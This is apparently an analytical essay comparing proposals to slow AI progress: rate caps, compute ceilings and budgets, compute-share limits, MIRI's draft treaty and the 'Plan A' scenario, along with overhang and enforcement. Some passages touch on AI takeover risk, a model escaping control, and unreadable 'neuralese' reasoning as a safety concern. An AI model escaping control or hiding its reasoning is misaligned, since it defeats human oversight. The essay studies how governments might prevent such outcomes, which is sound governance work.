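Even a perfect measure of capability would be only an indirect measure of danger. AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself, with independent assessors estimating the chance that each company's work leads to catastrophe. Unlike a cap on capability growth, this would reward companies for agreeing to use methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. But the limit could be weak, as in the group's own example, which allows each company a 1 per cent risk per month. For three companies over 18 months, that adds up to about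 a 40 per cent chance that AI permanently takes over. The group also admits that the estimates would be subjective and that a hostile government could misuse them. A cap on capability growth is cruder but less open to these two problems.

One advantage of a rate cap over AI Futures Project's limits on research compute is that it also adds time once models are stronger. The compute limits add time mainly while models are still fairly weak, and the group thinks time is worth more later, when AI can help with safety research. Under a cap of 3x a year, every tenfold increase takes 2.1 years, whatever the uncapped pace. That is 1.25 years longer than at an uncapped pace of 15x a year, and 1.65 years longer than at 170x.

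### How Plan A sets its pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is one of the most detailed plans for slowing AI down, but it gives no value for g. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown", which the group wants all major powers to join.

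In the scenario, governments stop new training runs in 2029, and *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a ban of about six months on compute-intensive AI research. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), research restarts in 2030 and companies improve their models until 2035, when AI equals top experts in every field. Capability growth then pauses until 2040.

Between 2030 and 2035, the plan has something close to a rate cap. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that AI would develop under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. They would go as fast as they could without compromising on safety, so the rate would depend on what they learn along the way.

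Alexander also gives reasons not to go too slowly. The deal might collapse, as other arms control treaties have. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips might build a decisive military AI in somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, which no inspector could prevent. Each of these is a reason to finish within a decade or two. In effect, the plan starts with a duration, and the yearly rate depends on how much progress has to fit into it.

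Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of that rate. Hamamoto reports them as about six years under Plan A, and about one year in an open race, to go from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. Progress under Plan A would therefore be a sixth as fast on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grew a millionfold in the one-year race, it would grow by an average of 10x a year under Plan A. That is more than three times the annual growth a 3x cap allows, although Kokotajlo describes the aim in the interview as research in which "there's progress every year but it's not crazy".

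By contrast, countries in the scenario set a numerical cap on economic growth of one doubling a year, using tradable permits for compute. Economic output is easier to measure than capability, and nobody has to decide in advance whether a particular doubling is safe to study.

Plan A tries to make most progress come from larger training runs and less from better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an idea once it has spread. Relying on larger training runs would also make a rate cap easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips. A commenter on the announcement AI Futures Project posted to an online forum doubts that this would work. He imagines an understaffed American agency trying to establish whether an Indian company's new training data has made its model smarter, while rivals copy the technique and presidents argue about other things. He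 doesn't think governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way and would rather restrict chips.

If he is right, this has serious consequences for a strict rate cap. Halving the speed of algorithmic progress reduces its yearly factor to the square root. Progress of 3x a year would fall to 1.7x, which leaves room under a 3x cap for some growth in compute. But if algorithms now improve by about 34x a year, as METR's findings might imply, half speed would still be 5.8x, which exceeds the cap even with no growth in compute.

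#### Who decides

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A details how the two countries would watch and threaten each other but barely covers how they would settle disagreements. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which is more favourable to the plan, describes openness about research as the main way to decide the rules. The first essay replies that openness lets governments see what there is to argue about, but leaves the outcome to whoever has more power.

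In the critic's example, which comes from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while people use it. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critic points out that agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. He expects that without such a procedure, governments would hesitate to let a rival destroy their data centres if the deal fails.

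One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better idea. He also argued that visible research and case-by-case bargaining would be a great improvement on the current race. The critic still thinks the lack of structure will keep countries from signing. He adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may never agree that an AI project has become dangerous.

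A numerical cap would supply some of what he finds missing. If two governments agreed on b, g and a way to measure capability, both would know before a dispute what each was allowed to build, and a breach would be easier to recognise than danger in general. They would still have to agree on the measurements, which can differ by half for a single invention. A cap would also not settle the argument over continual learning. In the scenario, American regulators object to continual learning because a model that learns after release can gain abilities nobody has tested. A rate cap would miss those gains too if the model were measured only on its release date.

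## Cumulative budgets and ceilings on compute

Several proposals limit chips or operations because these are easier to count than effective compute. They set a fixed total or a fixed maximum instead of a yearly rate. People tend to call all of these compute caps, although they limit quite different things.

A growth budget limits the total increase in effective compute over a period. A compute budget limits the total number of operations a company uses for training and experiments. A ceiling limits the training compute of any one model until somebody changes the rule. A share limit restricts the fraction of a company's compute that may go to research on more capable AI.

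| Rule | Example | Does splitting or faster release get round it? | Can a company use it all at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth budget | 100x in five years | No, the steps multiply to the same total | Yes, with a single 100x model |
| Compute budget | 10^28 FLOP in five years | No, every run draws on the same total | Yes, if it has enough chips |
| Ceiling per model | 10^25 FLOP | Only if stages of training count separately | Yes, any model may go straight to the limit |
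| Share limit | 15% of computing time | No, every job counts towards the share | Only within one accounting period |

Under a compute budget, a company can divide its compute among many models or put it all into one. Felipe Calero's essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use about 10 per cent of the compute that AI companies spend on research and development. This estimate comes from one company in one year, with some support from data on smaller Chinese firms. If this share holds generally, a company that gave up experiments for a year could make one run about ten times its usual size.

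A company could evade a compute ceiling by splitting training into rounds if each round counted separately. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, four rounds at the limit would produce a model trained with four times the permitted compute. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would prevent this by adding the compute used for fine-tuning to the original model's total. It would also include the parent model's compute in a distilled model's total, which the EU's count does not. But discarded trial models don't count, so a company could train fifty models just below the ceiling and keep the best.

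A limit on the share of compute used for capability research does not cap the absolute amount. At 15 per cent, a company with a million chips may use 150,000 of them for this research, and once it owns five million it may use 750,000. Limits on a company's total compute also give it a reason to split into several companies, as Calero notes, so regulators would have to count affiliates' compute together.

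### Why a fixed ceiling loosens over time

A ceiling on training compute, C, does not limit algorithmic efficiency, A. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a company that trains at the same ceiling every year gets 3x the effective compute after one year, 9x after two and 27x after three. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling as fast as algorithms improve.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute after three years under a fixed ceiling | Where a 10^24 FLOP ceiling must stand by then to prevent growth |
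|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 4.1x | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3x | 27x | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 6x | 216x | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 34x | about 39,000x | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP |

Proposals differ widely on where to set the initial ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, of which only four give a number. One sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be legal under the highest ceiling but 500 times over the lowest. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, then in a little over six years developers could stay under the lowest ceiling and still train models as capable as the highest ceiling allows today.

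Two of the plans also limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. If such a limit applied to the computers used for training, it would keep a company from reaching the ceiling quickly. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 116 days at the faster speed and more than three years at the slower one.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The lowest ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they can be confident it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* also lists a limit of 10^23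 FLOP on further training of a finished model.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They also want to stop before such a model exists, since governments would otherwise have to control how people use it as well as how companies train it.

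To find illegal runs, the coalition would track AI chips and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Better algorithms would undermine this limit too. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, then after three years a developer could do with one H100 what now takes 16. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough for illegal runs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

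They therefore add a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence, though they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. Part of their reason is steady progress, but a single invention can also bring several years' gains at once. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A ceiling would protect even less against an approach that was unlike today's deep learning and needed far less compute.

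Enforcing the ban would require monitoring people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor through intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

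### How less compute could slow algorithms

Limiting compute for experiments might slow algorithmic progress without banning ideas. Researchers find out whether a method works by trying it, often at several sizes, and a company with fewer chips can run fewer and smaller trials. A ceiling on compute for individual models may have some of the same effect, because some methods help only in large models. Calero gives the example of reasoning, which he thinks would have failed on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, however much compute researchers had for experiments.

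Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this effect. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, Y, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Their starting point is that Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Next they assume that algorithms improve through experiments. With X for the compute spent on experiments and k for a constant, the speed of improvement is:

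dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra progress comes from more experiments, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is k × X^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate and harder ideas lower it. When X grows steadily, the two effects come into balance within months, and from then on:

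growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that companies divide their R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so C and X grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows at a rate of:

γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. Its estimated value is about 0.45, so 10 times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

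From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, and found that it had also grown at a roughly constant rate since 2018. If both grew steadily, the ratio of their growth rates must have been constant. If that ratio holds, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

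They tested the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members share training methods but differ in compute. Under the model, the time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the families, and 95 per cent after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. But they don't consider the test decisive. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

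#### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that case, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than 2029 as the old trend implies. An 80 per cent success rate on month-long tasks would come seven years late. Easier milestones have shorter delays because companies reach them before the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening line may indicate, even a 50 per cent success rate on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

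Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and finishing it. This is a reason to expect compute scaling to slow even without any rule.

A regulator who froze experiment compute would go much further than OpenAI's projections. Under the model, algorithms would still improve, but more slowly each year. If β = 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes twice the work of the last, which is close to the ratio Davidson cited for image recognition. If algorithms were improving at 3x a year when the freeze began, their efficiency would grow 4.3x (1 + 3 × ln 3) over the next three years, compared with 27x under a ceiling that did not restrict experiments.

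#### Where the model could fail

The weakest assumption is that only compute, not labour, limits research. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster on the same chips. They also tried a version with human researchers, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6x a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

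AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than OpenAI's staff. If research labour grew 10x a year and compute 5x, halving the growth of compute would slow progress by only about 30 per cent under the same formula. METR found that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, so this scenario is not purely hypothetical. But these systems also need chips, so a limit that counts the compute they run on would restrict both labour and experiments.

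The historical data also can't show whether compute, staff or spending caused the progress, because all three grew steadily together. And Epoch AI found that the time horizon began growing faster in late 2024, which doesn't fit the steady growth the model requires.

### Moving compute from research to customers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which the AI Futures Project published in November, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that a company can use to make AI more capable. Companies would keep their chips but have to use most of them for other purposes. In the example on the proposal's website, the share used for capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Most of the rest goes to safety research and to programs that detect misuse.

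Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the very fast progress they expect once AI does AI research) by one year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

The model from Whitfill and colleagues gives a similar delay. Going from 66 to 15 per cent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 5x a year, its research compute returns to its old level after log 4.4 / log 5 years, or 11 months. Progress eventually returns to its former pace, about 11 months behind schedule. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Whitfill and colleagues exclude the explosion that Larsen and Dean want to delay. But the calculation suggests that a constant share would delay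 progress once but not slow it permanently. To slow it permanently, the regulator would have to lower the share repeatedly or limit the absolute amount.

#### Checking where the compute goes

Enforcement would depend on what Larsen and Dean call verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how many hours. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Any job that improves capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. Compute used by the company's own AI agents for capabilities research would count too.

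Some cases will remain unclear, and a company under pressure will try to exploit them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, say that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent, the most the cap allows, could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent over the cap.

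In August, AI Futures Project suggested an earlier version of the idea, in which companies would devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities. A company could evade the capabilities limit by paying an outside firm to generate training data through an ordinary customer account, or by training on its records of what customers did. The group would forbid both. It would also make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so that a company which disguised capabilities work as safety work would also help its competitors. It had no complete solution for companies stockpiling training data before the limit starts.

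Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research, including a waiting period for new models, also needs these disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

A year's delay is also longer than the American lead over China, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. It also points out that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits of this kind, but probably not all of it. To avoid losing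 that ground early, IFP, an American think tank, would move resources out of automated AI research only once the research passes a danger threshold.

### A hard cap with a tax below it

Calero would limit the absolute amount of compute that each company may use for R&D in a year. He would also add a tax below this cap that rises with each additional unit of compute, starting at a threshold high enough to exempt small firms. He gives no figures for the cap or the tax. He is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, and his essay is about how to carry one out if the need arises.

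Calero prefers a cap for dangers that may appear suddenly beyond some level, such as a model that escapes control, because a cap fixes the quantity. For harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption, he prefers a tax, which lets companies continue their most valuable research and give up the rest. However, the tax would slow companies less over time, because they would be willing to pay more as research became more profitable. The regulator would have to raise the rate to keep the same effect.

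He adds a ceiling on individual training runs because a company could otherwise put its whole allowance into one model. The ceiling would also make cheating harder, since a company might pass off many small experiments as work for customers but could hardly do so with one huge run. Regulators could roughly check compliance by subtracting the compute a company uses for customers from all the compute it owns.

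A company could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a structured argument that it can manage faster progress. This would reward safety work with compute, the resource that companies want most. Calero also warns that any cap on individual companies would slow the leaders first and let others catch up, while methods continue to spread through published papers. Some risks would get worse with more companies at the frontier.

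### Compute overhang

Ceilings and share limits, like waiting times, can cause a compute overhang. An overhang is the physical means to grow suddenly, and it exists whether or not the law ever permits such growth. It differs from the allowance saved up under a rate cap, which is a legal permission to grow.

Suppose a ceiling holds training compute constant for three years, while the compute companies could otherwise train with grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Companies can still use the better algorithms, so effective compute grows 27x under the ceiling. When the ceiling ends, the next model can use 125x as much compute (5 × 5 × 5). If the rule had instead stopped all new models, the first model afterwards could have about 3,400x the effective compute of the last one (27 × 125).

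A share limit leaves an overhang even though no chip is idle. The chips that serve customers can also do research, so a company that had obeyed the 15 per cent cap could return to 66 per cent almost as soon as the cap ended, giving it 4.4 times as much research compute.

Calero uses overhang to argue against short pauses. He thinks time is most valuable in what he calls a critical window, when models are advanced enough for researchers to study the coming dangers but not yet dangerous themselves. A six-month pause well before the window only postpones it. If companies then use up the overhang during the window, they pass through it faster than they would have without a pause. He prefers a limit that rises slowly and stays in force until the window is over.

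An overhang also causes problems while the limit is in force. As reaching the ceiling becomes cheaper, more companies and countries can break it, and each would gain more by doing so. MIRI's treaty has this problem because it lets existing chips keep running. A country that left the treaty could quickly start training a much larger model. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accepted the risk of keeping the chips to preserve the benefits of today's AI.

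The overhang may not keep growing at full speed. Chipmakers improve their products partly by making and selling them in large numbers. Calero suggests that a slowdown of several years could therefore slow hardware progress by reducing demand, though he isn't confident. But chips are scarce now, so other customers might buy many of those that research gave up, which would keep demand high and the overhang growing.

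### Dry tinder

Plan A has an unusually large overhang because it restrains software while countries keep building data centres. In July 2026, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compared this to people who stop a fire outside their city and then fill the city with wooden buildings. In the scenario, compute grows about 100x between 2030 and 2033 and another 100x by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the plan if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

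Unused algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. More countries would also have enough chips to try this, and each might fear that another would do so first.

One reader of the essay objected that compute can't speed up everything. If a trial takes a week to produce a result, owning more chips won't shorten it. To fit a year's progress into a day, researchers would have to get around nearly every such delay at once, with no time to check whether their shortcuts worked. Even a small amount of this serial time makes a large difference. For an explosion that would have lasted a year without Plan A, the table compares Forethought's calculation with one in which 5 per cent of that year is waiting that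 more chips can't shorten.

| Agreement collapses in | Speed-up from extra compute | Length if everything speeds up | Length if 5% can't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 25x | 15 days | 32 days |
| 2040 | about 600x | 14 hours | 19 days |

The objection makes the most extreme figures implausible, but even 19 days would give governments little time to act. How much the danger counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Forethought argues that a faster intelligence explosion would be little worse for someone who thinks an ordinary one would almost certainly kill everyone. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, Plan A could cause the event it is meant to avert.

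#### Threatening the data centres

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending encrypted messages. If one country broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres.

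Forethought doubts that a government would notice a violation and act on it within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here protect the country that cheated, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or its rival could soon rebuild. The rival might also have already copied its best model to a safe place. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, but governments would then need to place great trust in AI when they had most reason to doubt it.

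#### Growing through software instead

The alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let capability rise slowly through better software. Far less compute would then be available for a sudden jump in capability, so governments could pause again without creating a much larger danger. But a shortage of compute would push developers towards small models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, and these are probably less safe than large models that reason in readable text. Software is also easier to steal than data centres. Forethought thinks companies could make theft less of a problem by favouring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips.

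The paper leaves open which route is safer but favours beginning with software. If starting with software turned out badly, countries could still build more data centres, though this would take time. Countries that began with hardware would have to destroy enormously expensive data centres and factories to change course.

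## The same three years under each cap

In this invented scenario, a developer starts with a model whose effective compute is 1 and uses its full allowance for three years. Algorithms improve 3x a year. Under a ratio cap alone, the developer completes a generation every six months. If the law also requires 90 days between models, the developer finishes a new model every 90 days, starting on day 90.

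| Rule | Permitted level after three years | Largest single step |
|---|---|---|
| 4x ratio cap, six-month cycles | 4,096 | 4x |
| 4x ratio cap, 90-day minimum interval | about 17 million | 4x |
| Rate cap of 3x a year from a fixed line | 27 | 27x, at the end |
| Growth budget of 27x | 27 | 27x, even in the first month |
| Burst-and-rate rule, b = 2 and g = 3 | 54 | 2x |
| Ceiling on physical compute | 27 | 27x, at the end |

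The 4,096 figure depends on how fast the company works, and with monthly cycles it would be 4^36, or about 5 × 10^21. The 17 million figure is a legal maximum, because the 90-day interval limits the company to twelve models. That figure is higher than 4,096 only because the scenario assumes a slower schedule for the company that has no required interval.

The rate cap, the growth budget and the ceiling all let the company reach 27x within three years, but at different times. Under the growth budget, it may build a 27x model in the first month and then make no further gains. Under the rate cap, it can't reach 27x until the end of the third year, whether it takes one step or many. Under the ceiling, the company already trains with as much compute as the law allows, so it has to wait for better methods. It could then take a single 27x step only by training nothing for three years.

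The burst-and-rate rule permits a 54x increase because the company starts with a stored doubling. The company needs at least six steps to reach 54x. It can double on the first day and again every 7.6 months, which brings it to 32x after about 30 months, and then add a step of 1.7x at the end of the three years.

A 3x rate cap is fairly generous compared with *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which would permit about 4x growth in three years, as much as the ratio cap allows in a single step. The table has no row for a 90-day wait with no cap on step size, or for a limit on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, because neither sets an end level or a largest step.

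### Permitted growth is not predicted growth

The table shows the most growth each cap permits, which can be far more than a company could achieve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts recent growth in effective training compute at about 10x a year, or 1,000x over three years. The trend of 15x a year used in earlier examples gives about 3,400x. A 4x cap on six-month cycles permits 4,096x over the same period, so it would slow neither trend.

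It is much harder to say whether any company could grow 17-million-fold (7.2 orders of magnitude) in three years. That is well beyond any growth on record, but nobody can rule it out. Forethought estimates that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates AI research, though it admits to a fair amount of guesswork. It also estimates that each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency between 0.4 and 3.6 times, with a median of 1.2. If AI is improving its own software, progress speeds up when this number is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* concludes that dramatic gains within months are possible on a fixed stock of chips, even though experiments and long training runs would slow the process.

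Hardware could hold growth below the allowance too. Epoch AI thinks companies may be able to raise training compute 5x a year for only one or two more years, by using a larger share of their chips for training. After that, growth would have to slow.

Under the ceiling on physical compute, the figure of 27 is a prediction, because the rule permits any improvement in methods. It assumes three years of improvement at 3x a year. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that about half of recent AI progress came from software. Half of 10x a year on a logarithmic scale is 3.2x, which gives some support for 3x. But 3x could be too high for a company under a ceiling that also restricts experiments, because in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute to test them.

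### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table repeats the end levels with one change in each column. "Understated" means every comparison between two models records only half the true gain in algorithmic efficiency. "Twice as fast" means a year's algorithmic progress takes six months, so 3x a year becomes 9x.

| Rule | Original | Cycle time halves | Gains understated twofold | Algorithms twice as fast |
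|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x ratio cap, six-month cycles | 4,096 | about 17 million | about 262,000 | 4,096 |
| 4x ratio cap, 90-day interval | about 17 million | about 17 million | about 69 billion | about 17 million |
| Rate cap, 3x a year | 27 | 27 | 54 | 27 |
| Growth budget, 27x | 27 | 27 | 54 | 27 |
| Burst-and-rate rule | 54 | 54 | 108 | 54 |
| Ceiling on physical compute | 27 | 27 | 27 | 729 |

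Halving the cycle time squares the permitted level under the ratio cap without a required interval and changes nothing else.

Understating algorithmic gains loosens every rule that relies on measuring algorithms. It loosens the ratio caps most, because each 8x step passes for a 4x step. Under the rate cap and the budget, which have a fixed baseline, the error counts only once. Under the burst-and-rate rule, it has the same effect as raising b from 2 to 4, which also doubles the largest possible step. Inspectors enforce the ceiling by counting only operations, so understated algorithmic gains cannot loosen it.

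A factor-of-two error would be modest in this field. In the discussion of MIRI's catch-up estimate, the main reason given for distrusting the method is that its results span a wide range and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. For one band of capability, the compute needed appeared to fall by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000x, even with an influential model excluded.

Faster algorithms raise the level only under the physical ceiling, from 27 to 729, because gains from better methods count against the allowance under the other rules. This column assumes nothing else changes, but in practice a company with faster research might also finish its models sooner. That would raise the level under the ratio cap without an interval (the first row) too.

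#### If the agreement lapses after two years

Once a rule ends, the company can jump as far as its compute and algorithms allow. Suppose it could have grown 15x a year without any rule, 5x from compute and 3x from algorithms. After two years it would have reached 225 times its starting level.

A rate cap or a ceiling on physical compute would have held the company to 9, leaving a possible jump of 25x. The burst-and-rate rule would have held it to 18, for a jump of 12.5x, and the growth budget to 27, for a jump of 8.3x. The ratio cap would have permitted 256 with six-month cycles and about 65,000 with a 90-day interval. Neither version would have held the company back, so no overhang would have built up.

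If the unused hardware and methods kept arriving at full speed, the company could return to its old growth path soon after the agreement lapsed. It would then end the third year at about 3,400 under any of the rules, and the agreement would have delayed capability gains only while it lasted.

The size of the jump depends heavily on how fast unused hardware accumulates. A reader of the *0.2 OOMs/year target* who raised this problem assumed that access to compute improves by 15 to 20 per cent a year, which is 1.3x to 1.4x over two years, compared with 25x in the scenario. The kind of overhang also matters. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, unused software efficiency is the largest overhang and the one that developers use up fastest. That counts against a rate cap, because companies may have to leave new methods unused to comply with it. Under a ceiling on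 physical compute, the overhang is mostly hardware.

### Which harm each rule limits

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means, so supporters promise benefits that would never arrive and opponents attack plans that nobody supports. Part of the confusion is that people fear different things. Some fear a single surprising step in capability, others fear having too little time to respond, and others fear a final level of capability too high for people to control, however slowly developers reach it.

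| Rule | Surprising single step | Too little time to respond | Too high a final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap alone | Limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Ratio cap with minimum interval | Limited | At least the interval between models | Only by a very high maximum |
| Rate cap from a fixed line | Not limited if growth is saved up | Limited on average | Delayed |
| Growth budget | Only by the total | Not limited | Limited until the period ends |
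| Burst-and-rate rule | Limited | Limited | Delayed |
| Ceiling on physical compute | Not limited if methods jump | Depends on algorithms | Depends on algorithms |

A rate cap delays every level of capability without ruling any out. A cap of 3x a year permits 27 times the starting level after three years and about 59,000 times after ten. Someone who thinks AI should never pass a certain level therefore needs a ceiling on capability itself.

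OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues for limits of this kind. OpenAI warns that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. It would raise the limit as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Neither proposal gives a value, so the scenario can't include a row for either. A company far below such a limit could also reach it in one jump, unless another rule limited the size of each step.

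The bill that Representative Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose goes further than OpenAI's limits, which are meant to rise. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### What inspectors would have to see

#### Every model

A ratio cap requires inspectors to track each company's models individually. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 released models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median for models above 10^26 FLOP is 81. Epoch AI's *Model counts* makes similar projections for notable models only, and notes that, well below the frontier, the total number of published models could easily be four times higher. Unreleased models would add to these counts. Most of these models would not approach the limit, but inspectors would have to examine each one closely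 enough to confirm that.

Under a per-generation cap, a company has no reason to hide an intermediate model, because leaving it out makes the next step look bigger. The company may instead be tempted to present a barely tested checkpoint as a full generation and use it as the new baseline. Inspectors therefore have to check what was done with the model as well as how capable it is. If there is also a minimum interval between generations, they have to check when training began or ended, which outsiders now learn mostly from the companies.

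Special hardware could do part of this work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would let a state prove how much compute went into a particular model, or that no model above a threshold had been trained on a given set of chips. The devices could also require capability tests during training and stop the run if the model scored too high. Under a cap on effective compute, inspectors with proof of compute would still have to estimate the gain from better methods.

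#### The best model on a given date

Under a rate cap, inspectors need to compare only one model per company with the reference, no matter how many others the company has made. They still have to be sure the company isn't hiding a stronger one. A growth budget needs the same comparison but no yearly line. The burst-and-rate rule needs more frequent checks, since a company could break it within a month.

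The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* doubts that anyone could enforce a speed limit between rival states. Amodei compares his proposed limit on self-improvement to SALT, the Cold War arms talks that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance.

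The objection is strong against remote monitoring but weaker against inspectors who work inside the companies, who could test unreleased models directly if they had full access. Companies have so far withheld that access, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

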